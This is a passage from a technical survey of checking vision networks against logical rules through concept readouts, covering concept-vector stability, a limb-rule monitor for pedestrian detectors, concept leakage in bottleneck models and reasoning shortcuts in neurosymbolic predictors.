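Calibration is also an average over many pixels, most of which don't matter to a monitor. The limb rule raises its alarms at pixels where the detector hasn't found a person. Because arms mostly appear where it has, an arm score of 0.9 at the alarm pixels may well be right much less than 90 per cent of the time, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated over the whole test set.

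### Training the same concept model twice

Two engineers who train a concept model for "leg" on the same layer of the same detector should ideally get the same result. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) tested this on three detectors and three image classifiers in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. For each concept and layer, they trained 15 concept vectors from different starting conditions, with 80 example images per concept for training and 20 for testing. They calculated a stability score by multiplying the average F1 score by the average *cosine similarity* between the vectors. F1 combines the share of real examples found with the share of detections that are correct. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

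The shape of the vector mattered most. A vector with a separate weight for every filter at every position has so many weights that many different directions separate the few examples about equally well. In one layer of the detector YOLOv5, such vectors had an average F1 score of 0.941 but a cosine similarity of only 0.664, an angle of about 48 degrees. Two such concept models largely agree on the test images but may disagree on others. Averaging the activations over all positions leaves one weight per filter, as in Schwalbe's pixel-wise models. The best layers of the three detectors then reached stability scores of 0.915, 0.882 and 0.909. More examples also helped, though the gain from 60 to 80 was usually small.

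These high scores don't carry over to street scenes. For the detectors, Mikriukov and colleagues cut out patches showing heads, legs and torsos and pasted them onto random noise. They had found the patches by searching YOLOv5's activations for recurring patterns, so that network was already known to represent these concepts. Telling a leg from a head against random noise is also much easier than outlining an arm in a photograph.

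Concept vectors also vary because engineers often draw the examples that *don't* show the concept at random from a large collection. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, a concept vector's variance is inversely proportional to N, the number of these random examples. They varied N from 10 to 300, with 50 vectors at each value, and found roughly this pattern in every model they tried. The models included ViT-B/16, a *vision transformer*, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, and the image-processing parts of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, two models that connect pictures with text.

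But a steadier vector doesn't always make the results computed from it steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau also studied a measure that counts the images for which a concept pushes the network towards a given class. Its variance often stopped falling as N grew, because the count depends only on whether each image's value is above or below zero, and values close to zero keep changing sign. A rule check that converts readouts to true or false has a similar weakness at pixels near the threshold, though fuzzy truth values avoid the sudden jump.

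The 1/N result concerns random draws from one collection of images. Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, found that vectors for the same concept could point in quite different directions when they came from different datasets. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed that the choice of contrasting examples also matters. In a network that recognises skin cancer, concept models for clinical features were 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random images as the contrast, which is little better than chance, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The examples can also tie a concept to a location. When every striped object in the training images was on the left, Nicolson and colleagues got a vector for "stripes on the left".

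Nicolson and colleagues also compared concept vectors from different layers, calling two vectors consistent if adding one to an earlier layer's activations has the same effect as adding the other to a later layer's. They prove that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is a linear part plus a part that repeats at regular steps along the concept's direction. A trained network is unlikely to have this form. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the vectors for "striped" in two layers had more similar effects than random vectors did, but were not equivalent.

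Concept models can be accurate in two layers and still disagree about how a concept affects the output. In a network trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, concept models recognised shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy in every layer tested. Yet moving the activations towards "cross" appeared to make a certain class more likely in one layer and less likely in another. In ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest for 14 per cent of concept-class pairs. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers. A monitor that reads "arm" from a single layer may therefore depend on one aspect of the concept that happened to score well in training.

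The evidence for vision transformers is still limited. Wenkmann and Garreau show that their concept vectors become more stable as the number of random examples grows, but a stable vector can still identify the concept poorly. Nicolson and colleagues offer only preliminary results on location. Wenkmann and Garreau, like Mikriukov and colleagues, retrained only the concept vectors and left the networks unchanged. Retraining the detector itself changes its activations, so the old concept models may no longer fit. Engineers would have to train, calibrate and test them again before relying on any rule that uses them.

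## What have rule checks on a vision network's internal concepts found?

In 2022, Schwalbe and colleagues built a check from the limb rule. They read eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles from the inner layers of Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, and compared these readouts with each detector's own person boxes on the MS COCO validation photographs. The check runs without labels. Evaluating it requires labels of people, which COCO already had, because an alarm is useful only if it tends to occur where the detector has missed someone.

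### One pixel under four logics

Each pixel inside a person box gets that box's confidence score. Suppose one pixel has a person score of 0.3, an arm readout of 0.8 and 0 for the other four readouts. How badly it breaks the rule depends on how "if … then" is defined. Schwalbe and colleagues compared three fuzzy logics with Boolean logic, which first turns every score into true or false. In the table, a is the truth value of the condition and b is the truth value of the consequence.

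| Logic | Truth of "if A then B" | Rule at this pixel | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − a + ab | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gödel | max(1 − a, b) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Boolean, threshold 0.5 | false only if a reaches 0.5 and b does not | false | 1 |

The alarm value is 1 minus the truth of the rule. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, all four logics raise an alarm here, though Łukasiewicz logic barely does. They differ more in milder cases. If the arm readout is 0.9 and the person score is 0.6, the rule is fully satisfied under Boolean logic, while the fuzzy logics give alarm values between 0.3 and 0.4.

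The logics also differ in how they join the five readouts with "or". For a pixel with an arm readout of 0.3, a wrist readout of 0.25 and no person, Boolean logic discards both readouts, Gödel logic keeps the larger one, 0.3, and product logic combines them into 0.475. Łukasiewicz logic adds them to get 0.55, which is enough for an alarm.

The main experiments simplified the rule by dropping the allowance for a nearby person box and comparing the two sides at exactly the same pixel. A graded allowance over a 25-by-25-pixel window had improved results in preliminary tests, but it took too much memory. Without the allowance, an arm readout that spills over the edge of a correct person box breaks the rule.

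### From pixels to pictures

To keep such stray pixels from setting off the alarm, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm values over every window of 33 by 33 pixels, which is about as tall as a typical head in the test pictures. They used the highest average as the alarm value of the whole picture.

They used the same procedure to determine which pictures were actually faulty. A pixel counted as overlooked if it lay inside the marked box of a real person and the detector's person score there was 0.5 or lower. A picture counted as faulty if overlooked pixels filled at least half of some window. This definition therefore covers people the detector missed, found with low confidence or enclosed in too small a box. Under it, 27.7 per cent of the test pictures were faulty.

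Scores for whole pictures can make the rule look better at finding overlooked people than it is, because an alarm counts as a success even when it's triggered by a different part of the picture from the one containing the error. For example, the monitor gets a success if the detector overlooks a cyclist on the left and the arm readout responds to a lamp bracket on the right.

The results for single pixels look good, but most of the comparisons behind them are easy. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen overlooked pixel has a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen pixel of any other kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The monitor reached 0.829 to 0.834 on Mask R-CNN and 0.840 to 0.847 on EfficientDet, depending on the logic and on whether the concept models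 were calibrated. However, most of the other pixels show sky, floor or furniture, where all readouts are close to zero, so they are easy to rank below a pixel on an overlooked arm.

For whole images, the AUC fell to between 0.619 and 0.632 on Mask R-CNN and between 0.671 and 0.696 on EfficientDet. The AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen faulty image a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen faultless one.

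### Compared with an alarm on every picture

A monitor that raises an alarm on every single picture needs no concepts at all. It has a *recall* of 1, since it catches every faulty picture. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are right, equals the share of pictures that are faulty. An F score combines the two:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where P is the precision and R the recall. F1 treats them equally, F10 strongly favours recall and F0.1 strongly favours precision. With 27.7 per cent of pictures faulty, the constant alarm has an F1 of 2 × 0.277 / 1.277 = 0.43 and an F10 of 0.975. The best that the limb rule achieved on Mask R-CNN, under any logic, was an F1 of 0.466 and an F10 of 0.975.

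Schwalbe and colleagues state the 27.7 per cent fault rate once, without naming a detector, but the exact match on F10 suggests it is Mask R-CNN's. They give no separate rate for EfficientDet. Its best F10 was 0.993 under every logic, and if that figure also comes from a monitor that raises an alarm on every picture, then 57 to 60 per cent of its pictures were faulty. EfficientDet's rate can't be 27.7 per cent, because an F10 of 0.993 would then require an AUC above 0.70, which no version reached. Part of the difference between the detectors may come from how faults are defined. A 33-pixel window covers a smaller share of the scene in EfficientDet's 640-pixel-wide pictures than in Mask R-CNN's 400-pixel-wide ones, so smaller gaps count as faults for EfficientDet.

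| | Constant alarm | Limb rule, best threshold | Limb rule, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, F1 | 0.43 | 0.455–0.466 | 0.144–0.295 |
| Mask R-CNN, F10 | 0.975 | 0.975 | |
| Mask R-CNN, F0.1 | 0.28 | 0.421–0.492 | |
| EfficientDet, F1 | 0.72–0.75 (inferred) | 0.749–0.755 | 0.411–0.592 |
| EfficientDet, F10 | 0.993 (assumed) | 0.993 | |
| EfficientDet, F0.1 | 0.57–0.60 (inferred) | 0.895–0.899 | |

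When used to catch most errors, the limb rule was barely better than flagging everything as an error. Schwalbe and colleagues write that the rule recovered most of EfficientDet's errors, and they report a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60. Flagging everything would give a recall of 1 at a precision of about 0.58, if the inferred error rate is right.

The rule did much better at picking out a few suspicious pictures. At one threshold on EfficientDet, it caught at least a tenth of the faulty pictures with a precision of at least 0.95. In a set of 1,000 pictures, 580 of them faulty, that would mean about 61 alarms, 58 of them right, whereas 61 pictures drawn at random would include about 35 faulty ones. The gain was smaller on Mask R-CNN. Its best F0.1 of 0.492 implies that at any threshold where the rule caught at least 5 per cent of the faulty pictures, no more than about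 54 per cent of its alarms were right. That is still about twice the precision of the constant alarm, and would be useful to an engineer looking for instructive failures in a large unlabelled collection.

The "best" thresholds were chosen on the test pictures themselves, so a monitor in real use would do somewhat worse. At the default threshold of 0.5, every version had a lower F1 than the constant alarm. Fuzzy logic helped most at this default threshold. On Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz logic with calibrated readouts reached an F1 of 0.295, about twice the 0.144 of its Boolean counterpart, probably in part because it adds up several weak readouts. The advantage nearly vanished with tuned thresholds.

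Geometry may explain why a threshold of 0.5 worked so badly. An arm running straight up through a 33-pixel window must be about 17 pixels wide to fill half of it. At the limb width used in the training masks, a person with an arm that wide would be about 330 pixels tall in a 400-by-400-pixel picture. Real readouts are blurrier than the masks and body parts can lie close together, which can raise the average, but an overlooked person in the middle distance would rarely bring it to 0.5.

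A monitor that always raises an alarm is also a very weak baseline. A stronger one would learn to predict the detector's failures directly from its activations, without concepts or rules. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring detectors that work with laser scans, lists several monitors that use activations this way, including one that predicts a detector's accuracy on each frame. Schwalbe and colleagues compared only versions of their own rules with each other, so their results don't show whether labeling arms and legs is a better use of effort than labeling the detector's mistakes.

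### People without body parts

The reverse rule, "a person should have a body part", is meant to catch boxes that the detector draws around things other than people. For each predicted box, the monitor compares the person score with the body-part readouts inside it. Schwalbe and colleagues counted a box as false if its score was above 0.5 and the boxes of real people covered less than 20 per cent of it. This applied to 1.60 per cent of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet's.

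With calibrated readouts, the best F1 was 0.251 for Mask R-CNN and 0.118 for EfficientDet. Among 10,000 boxes from Mask R-CNN, 160 would be false, and an F1 of 0.25 could mean, for example, 160 alarms, 40 of them correct. In that case, a car that braked less firmly whenever this monitor flagged a pedestrian detection as false would be wrong to do so three times out of four. Still, flagging every box would give an F1 of only 0.03, so this rule beats a constant alarm by a wider margin than the limb rule does. The rule worked better on large boxes than on very small ones, for which the 33-pixel window was too big.

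This monitor's AUC was about 0.93 on Mask R-CNN and as high as 0.986 on EfficientDet, but vacuous satisfaction may account for part of that. By definition, a false box has a score above 0.5, and any box with a low score satisfies the rule vacuously, whatever it contains. If the test included many low-scoring candidate boxes, as EfficientDet's tiny share of false boxes suggests, a monitor could have ranked the boxes fairly well by score alone, without checking for arms.

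### Why a consistency score of 0.99 means little

Schwalbe and colleagues also scored each detector's overall consistency with the limb rule by averaging the rule's truth value over all pixels of all test pictures. Mask R-CNN scored between 0.991 and 0.994, depending on the logic and the calibration, and EfficientDet between 0.975 and 0.988.

A detector that never reports a person can still score highly on this rule. Its person score is 0 everywhere, so in product logic the truth of the rule at each pixel is 1 − a, where a is the body-part readout, and the overall score is 1 minus the average readout. If body parts fill 2 per cent of the pixels and the readouts are perfect, the detector scores 0.98, which is within the range of the real EfficientDet. A detector whose inner layers contained no trace of body parts would score 1.

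The detectors can also be compared by how far their scores fall short of 1. In product logic with calibrated readouts, the shortfall was 0.009 for Mask R-CNN and 0.023 for EfficientDet, about two and a half times as large. But the shortfall depends on the concept models as well as the detector. Calibrating the readouts lowered EfficientDet's score from 0.982 to 0.977, although the detector and its boxes stayed the same. Before calibration, the two detectors' scores differed by 0.010, and EfficientDet's shortfall was only about twice Mask R-CNN's.

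The ranking of the two detectors seems sound. Mask R-CNN ranked first in every variant of the rule that Schwalbe and colleagues tried, even though its limb readouts were more accurate and should, if anything, have exposed more breaches. But the ordinary overlap score of the person boxes ranks the detectors in the same order, so the consistency score added little to what a direct test had already shown.

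Schwalbe and colleagues know about the effect and recommend averaging only over the region to which a rule's condition applies, where possible. Some of their most useful findings came from searching for the least consistent pictures, leaving out pixels with almost no alarm value. Mask R-CNN tended to draw too small a box around people when an object or their own posture split their visible body into separate parts. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered or cut off by the edge of the picture. These observations come from selected pictures and don't show how often the errors occur, but an engineer can act on them, for instance by adding more pictures of half-hidden people to the training data.

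### Which side is wrong?

The alarm value of 0.56 in the worked example doesn't show whether the detector missed a real arm, the readout misclassified a wing mirror as an arm, or the rule lacked an exception for mannequins.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare overlooked limbs are. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 patches outside the person boxes, and 20 of them show a real arm. If the readout marks 12 of these and 3 per cent of the other 980, it raises 41 alarms, 29 of them false. A more accurate detector overlooks fewer arms, so a larger share of the alarms will be false even if the readout is equally good. This may partly explain why precision was lower on Mask R-CNN than on EfficientDet.

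*When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) predicts concepts from images and then looks for broken rules, but it counts a case as a true anomaly if the correct labels break a rule. A good result on that test shows that a system recognises unusual scenes, such as one with a puppet in it. It doesn't show how many of a detector's errors a rule exposes, which Schwalbe and colleagues tried to measure.

### People the network misses twice

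The monitor raises no alarm when the detector and the readout both miss a pedestrian, as with the dusk-blind detector. The monitor's design makes such cases likely because the readout and the person box both depend on the layers up to the one that the concept model reads, so any information lost in those layers is unavailable to both.

The harm from this depends on how often the two fail on the same people, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracies. But the figures in the 2022 paper allow a rough estimate of how many faulty pictures the monitor catches. At the default threshold, product logic without calibration had an F1 of 0.244 on Mask R-CNN. Assuming the inferred fault rate, and that its alarms were at least as precise as flagging every picture, it caught between 14 and 22 per cent of the faulty pictures. The same assumptions give 33 to 44 per cent for EfficientDet. Lower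 thresholds catch more faulty pictures but cause more false alarms.

Shared errors explain only some of the cases in which the rule fails to trigger. The rule checks only the listed body parts, so a visible torso never triggers it. The list also has no readout for "head", although the rule in words begins with heads. It uses eyes instead, which don't help when a pedestrian behind a parked car has her back to the camera. Some limbs are also too thin to fill the window.

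Other monitors have the same problem. One common method treats low-confidence boxes as a warning sign, but *TRIM* points out that an overlooked object may leave no candidate box. The limb rule has an advantage over this method when the inner layers detect an arm and the later layers lose it. Schwalbe and colleagues show photographs where this seems to have happened, and the high precision on a tenth of EfficientDet's faulty pictures suggests that these are not isolated cases. The most useful figure still missing is how many people are overlooked in this way.

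### Learning the rule from the network

Researchers can also try to extract the rule a network already follows, instead of testing the network against a rule they wrote. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) did this in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, using *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that cover as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

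The Picasso dataset contains artificial images of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth are either in their proper places or mixed up. Three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, learned to tell the two kinds apart with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Concept models then located the eyes, noses and mouths from the networks' inner layers. A program took the midpoint of each patch the concept models marked and recorded which parts lay above or to the left of others. For each network, the rule learner produced a rule from 100 pictures described in this way and the network's answers. The rule for VGG16 was, in effect, that a picture shows a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose.

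The rules agreed with the networks on 99.05 to 99.75 per cent of 1,998 test pictures. The 100 pictures used to learn the rules came from the same set, but they are too few to change the result much. The concept models had overlap scores as low as 0.23, so a rather poor outline can be enough when a rule needs only the rough position of a nose. Inductive learners seem to tolerate noisy concepts in other settings too. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), one perfectly recovered rules like "a blue sphere and a yellow cube" from imperfect readings of synthetic scenes, though it failed on other types of rule.

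The 99 per cent agreement is weaker evidence about the networks' reasoning than it seems, because all three networks classified more than 99 per cent of the pictures correctly. A correct definition of a face for this dataset, written without examining the networks, would therefore have agreed with each of them just as often. Testing whether VGG16 works by the extracted rule would require pictures on which that rule and alternative rules disagree. For example, the rule accepts a face with a single eye, and one could easily paste together such a picture and check whether VGG16 classifies it as a face. Rabold and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they did not check whether eyes, nose and mouth cover everything that the networks respond to.

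A network with a built-in concept layer removes some of this doubt, because its rules are part of the computation. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) describes such a network, trained on portraits of celebrities. Every usable rule it had learned for "wavy hair" contained the condition "not bald", so a simple program could confirm that it never predicts wavy hair when its value for "bald" is true. This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to answer, so the network could still predict wavy hair for a bald man if it wrongly computed "bald" as false.

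### Retraining a network that breaks a rule

Schwalbe and Schels proposed in 2020 that engineers retrain a network that breaks a rule. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) tried a small version of this in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*. They used *logic tensor networks*, a framework from Serafini and d'Avila Garcez's *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016) in which logical formulas have fuzzy truth values. These values change smoothly with the network's weights, so training can raise a formula's truth value the same way it normally reduces errors.

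They attached concept models for stripes and for the horse family, among others, to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, using 150 pictures of each concept and as many without it. The rule "a striped animal of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 pictures. They then showed the network a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, and it answered "zebra". To correct this they added the rule

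horse family ∧ striped ∧ ¬black-and-white → ¬zebra

This rule's truth value rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five iterations, and the zebra score for the quagga dropped to 0.08.

A network could satisfy the new rule vacuously, by ceasing to register the stripes. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez checked this for the quagga and found that the combined readout for "horse family and striped" was still 0.97, so the repair worked as intended for this one picture. The value of 0.94 is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of animals in the test, and ordinary zebras, being black and white, satisfy the rule vacuously. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, also by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, presents the same experiment with identical numbers. Neither version reports whether GoogLeNet still recognised its other classes as well as before. For a pedestrian detector, that would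 be the first thing to test, because a repair that made it better at detecting half-hidden people could also make it worse at night.

### How far the results reach

The evidence for checking rules on a trained detector through attached concept models comes mainly from two convolutional networks, five body parts, two rules and one collection of everyday photographs. *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, the description of a student thesis at the University of Lübeck, where Schwalbe now works, acknowledges that the approach has "only been showcased on a very small setup". It leaves open how well the method finds errors with other network types, data and rules. The student is to compare several detectors, including vision transformers, on general photography and driving data, and to measure how closely broken rules correlate with wrong predictions,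 which is the question that the results so far leave most in doubt.

The experiment may need changes before it works on newer networks. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, explain that nearly all methods for locating a concept assume that each position in the activation grid describes the same position in the picture. Vision transformers break this link, so the limb rule cannot compare an arm and a person at the same pixel. Lee and colleagues also note that the field has studied almost only still images. A driving system, for instance, needs to tell a pedestrian from an advertisement on the side of a lorry. If the advertisement shows a person with a head and two arms, a detector that reports a pedestrian there satisfies both of the 2022 rules. It may take several frames of video to notice that the supposed pedestrian never moves relative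 to the lorry.

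## Does a detected concept mean what its label says, and does the network use it?

When a detector reports the person on a lorry's advertisement as a pedestrian, the arm readout has at least responded to a picture of an arm. But a readout can also respond to something its label doesn't describe, and a rule check then compares the detector's output with the wrong property. Even an accurate arm readout may pick up information that the detector never uses to find people, in which case the check compares the output with a property that has no influence on it.

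### Scores that carry more than the concept

Researchers have studied what concept scores mean mainly in concept bottleneck models, whose later layers receive only those scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation that such a model would do badly with only one concept. The models had to predict the severity of osteoarthritis from 36,369 X-ray images, and the concepts were ten clinically relevant findings.

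They compared three ways of training. An *independent* bottleneck learns to predict the findings from the image and, separately, to predict severity from the true findings. A *sequential* bottleneck learns to predict severity from its own predicted findings instead. A *joint* bottleneck learns everything at once, by minimising

error in severity + λ · (error in the findings)

where λ is a weight that the engineer chooses. As a yardstick, Margeloiu and colleagues also fed the true findings into the part of the independent model that predicts severity. The table gives the root mean square error, so lower is better.

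| Model | With one finding | With all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With only one finding, the joint model predicted severity almost as well as with ten, and much better than a model given the true value of that finding. The joint model's score for the finding must have carried other information about severity. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

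A finding's score can carry extra information because the finding has only a few possible values, while the score can fall anywhere between them. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "present", but later layers can learn to use the difference as a signal for something else. Joint training encourages this because any such signal that improves the severity prediction lowers the total error. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage occurs when a model passes on these unrounded scores. Later work also found leakage in sequential bottlenecks. Fuzzy rule checks rely on the same unrounded scores.

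Leakage is hard to notice because the model's answers stay as good or improve, and its concept scores can still be accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male". The paper proposes a test that uses only the concepts whose true values correlate most weakly with the answer. A tester trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from these concepts' true values and one from the model's scores for them. If the classifier trained on the scores predicts better, the scores contain information that their labels don't describe.

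Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which parts of a picture a concept score responds to. In a model that identifies bird species, the score for "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not respond to the legs. They concede that their tracing tools may be poorly suited to bottleneck models. Another possible explanation is that all pictures of one species had the same concept labels, so the model could recognise the species from the whole bird and infer its leg colour. It would then report the species' usual leg colour even if the legs were hidden or painted another colour.

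*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) concludes that leakage makes it unreliable to interpret a model through its concepts, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) still describe it as a known weakness of models that look promising for high-risk uses. The titles of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggest that not everyone considers leakage a fault. If the list of concepts is incomplete, extra information in the scores can compensate. This helps someone who only wants accurate answers, but a verifier has more reason to object, because a rule about arms then constrains a score that represents both arms and something else.

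An attached concept model like the one Schwalbe and colleagues used can't leak in this way, because the detector was finished before the concept model existed and none of the detector's layers takes the concept score as input. But the concept model can still learn to respond to whatever appeared with arms in its training pictures, such as sleeves.

### Pedestrians that count as red lights

A concept can also acquire the wrong meaning because the rule itself allows it. Take a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go:

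(RedLight ∨ Pedestrian) ↔ Stop

Engineers can build this rule into a *neurosymbolic predictor*, in which a network computes the concepts from the camera image and a logical layer derives the action from them. They usually train it on images labelled only with the correct action, because labelling every concept is expensive. Suppose the network learns to swap the two concepts.

| In the scene | What the network registers | Derived action | Correct action |
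|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop |

The car obeys the rule and takes the correct action on every input. More training images with the same kind of label wouldn't help, even if they covered every possible situation. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a way of satisfying a rule with concepts whose meanings don't match their labels.

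In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a network registers pedestrians as red lights. They then imagine someone reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on even when there are people in the road.

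Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that a shortcut does no harm as long as only the actions matter and the rule stays the same, but warn that it undermines verification. To prove that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians, a verifier needs a definition of "pedestrian". If that definition comes from the network with the swapped concepts, the proof can succeed, but it shows that the ambulance stops for red lights. In the terms used for pedestrian detectors, the ambulance has perfect internal consistency but fails in factual compliance.

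### When a rule fixes what its concepts mean

Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that one can count the shortcuts a rule allows. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network registers, and β the function that derives the action. The network's errors go unnoticed if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of functions α that meet this condition, minus one for the correct reading, is the number of shortcuts. (This counts only networks that always register the same combination for the same true concepts.)

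Under the stop rule, only one combination leads to "go", so the network has to read an empty road correctly. Three combinations lead to "stop", and the network may read each of them as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 functions, of which 26 are shortcuts. The number grows quickly as concepts are added. If a third concept, "green light", is added and the rule ignores it, six combinations lead to "stop" and two to "go", so there are 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 functions.

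Engineers can shrink this number by restricting what the network uses to detect each concept. If its value for "pedestrian" can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and its value for "red light" only on whether there is a red light, the stop rule leaves a single possibility. When neither is present, the network has to mark both as absent, or the car would stop. When only a pedestrian is present, it has to mark the pedestrian as present, because nothing else could make the car stop. Marconato and colleagues call this property *disentanglement*. It is easy to arrange when each concept has its own picture, as with two handwritten digits, but harder in a street scene, where the pedestrian and the traffic light appear in the same picture.

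Even a disentangled network needs suitable training scenes. If every pedestrian in the training data stands at a red light, the car can learn to stop for red lights without learning to detect pedestrians. It would then act correctly in every training scene but hit a pedestrian who crosses while the car's light is green.

Other remedies add information. A second task that uses the same concepts, such as driving an ambulance that may run red lights, rules out readings that work only for the first task. The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, and labeling every concept in every combination leaves only the correct reading. Marconato and colleagues also considered requiring the network to preserve enough information to reconstruct the picture. This stops it from merging two different situations but would not prevent the swap, which keeps the four combinations distinct.

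The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the conditions under which a count of zero shortcuts means that the network has learned the right concepts. The image must determine which concepts are present, and the concepts must determine the correct answer. There must be no advantage for the logical layer in hedging between combinations of concepts that lead to different answers. The network must also fit the training distribution perfectly, given unlimited data. It then identifies the concepts correctly in every situation that the training distribution covers. A real network meets these conditions approximately at best, and the guarantee doesn't extend to situations absent from training.

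In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study the case in which each of a network's outputs stands for exactly one concept, but we don't know which. They prove that a set of rules can determine the assignment only if swapping any two concepts breaks the rules. The stop rule fails this condition, but meeting it isn't enough. In their counterexample, three outputs must stand for the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and each number must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks this rule, yet the assignments 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all satisfy it.

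Takemura and colleagues also show that deciding whether the intended assignment is the only one is coNP-complete. An alternative is easy to check once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all alternatives in every case. When alternatives remain, a few labels may be enough to eliminate them. In one of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require two pairs of them to each add up to 3. Eight assignments fit. Learning the true digit for one output leaves two assignments, and a second well-chosen label leaves only the correct one. Similarly, one label would reveal the swap in the stop rule. It would help less with a network that merges pedestrians and red lights into one signal, because no renaming of that network's outputs is correct.

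### How often networks take shortcuts

A network trained with a rule that allows shortcuts may or may not learn one, so Marconato and colleagues measured how often it happens. They tested three methods. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that lead to the right answer, the semantic loss penalises combinations that contradict the rule, and logic tensor networks use fuzzy truth values. For each method, they collected 30 training runs that fitted the data almost perfectly and counted how many had learned a shortcut.

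| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones among three bits odd? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What is the sum of two handwritten digits? | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, with disentanglement | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The training data contained every combination of bits or digits, so the shortcuts were not due to gaps in the data.

Disentanglement was no longer enough when the training data had gaps. In another experiment, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. With disentanglement as the only remedy, they got most sums right but misread nearly every digit. The average F1 score was between 85 and 99 per cent for the sums, depending on the method, and at most 0.3 per cent for the digits. No remedy worked reliably alone, but some combinations that included digit labels raised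 the digit score above 95 per cent for two of the three methods.

In a smaller experiment, networks that learned two tasks had much higher digit scores than networks that learned one. Those that learned only to add scored about zero, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78 per cent. Networks that learned both scored at least 98 per cent.

Marconato and colleagues got a less extreme result with real street scenes. They trained DeepProbLog on a driving dataset with four possible actions and 21 concepts, such as "road clear" and "obstacle". They chose DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the actions comply with the rules.

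| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a penalty for favouring a few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. A network that learned its concepts from concept labels alone reached only 60.3, so some concepts were hard to recognise, and the labels for turning left were poor. Against that fairer baseline, training on actions lowered concept quality by roughly 20 points without making the actions any worse. The guarantee of compliance did not prevent this because it covers only the step from concepts to actions.

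These rates don't apply to the limb rule, because its concept models learned "arm" from pictures with the arms marked, without using the rule. But if engineers use a broken rule to retrain a detector, as in the quagga experiment, the detector can satisfy the rule by changing what its activations mean.

### Readable but unused

A perfect arm readout could still come from a kerbside detector that carries information about arms only as a by-product. To find out what the arm's representation contributes, a tester can examine the concept model first and then the detector.

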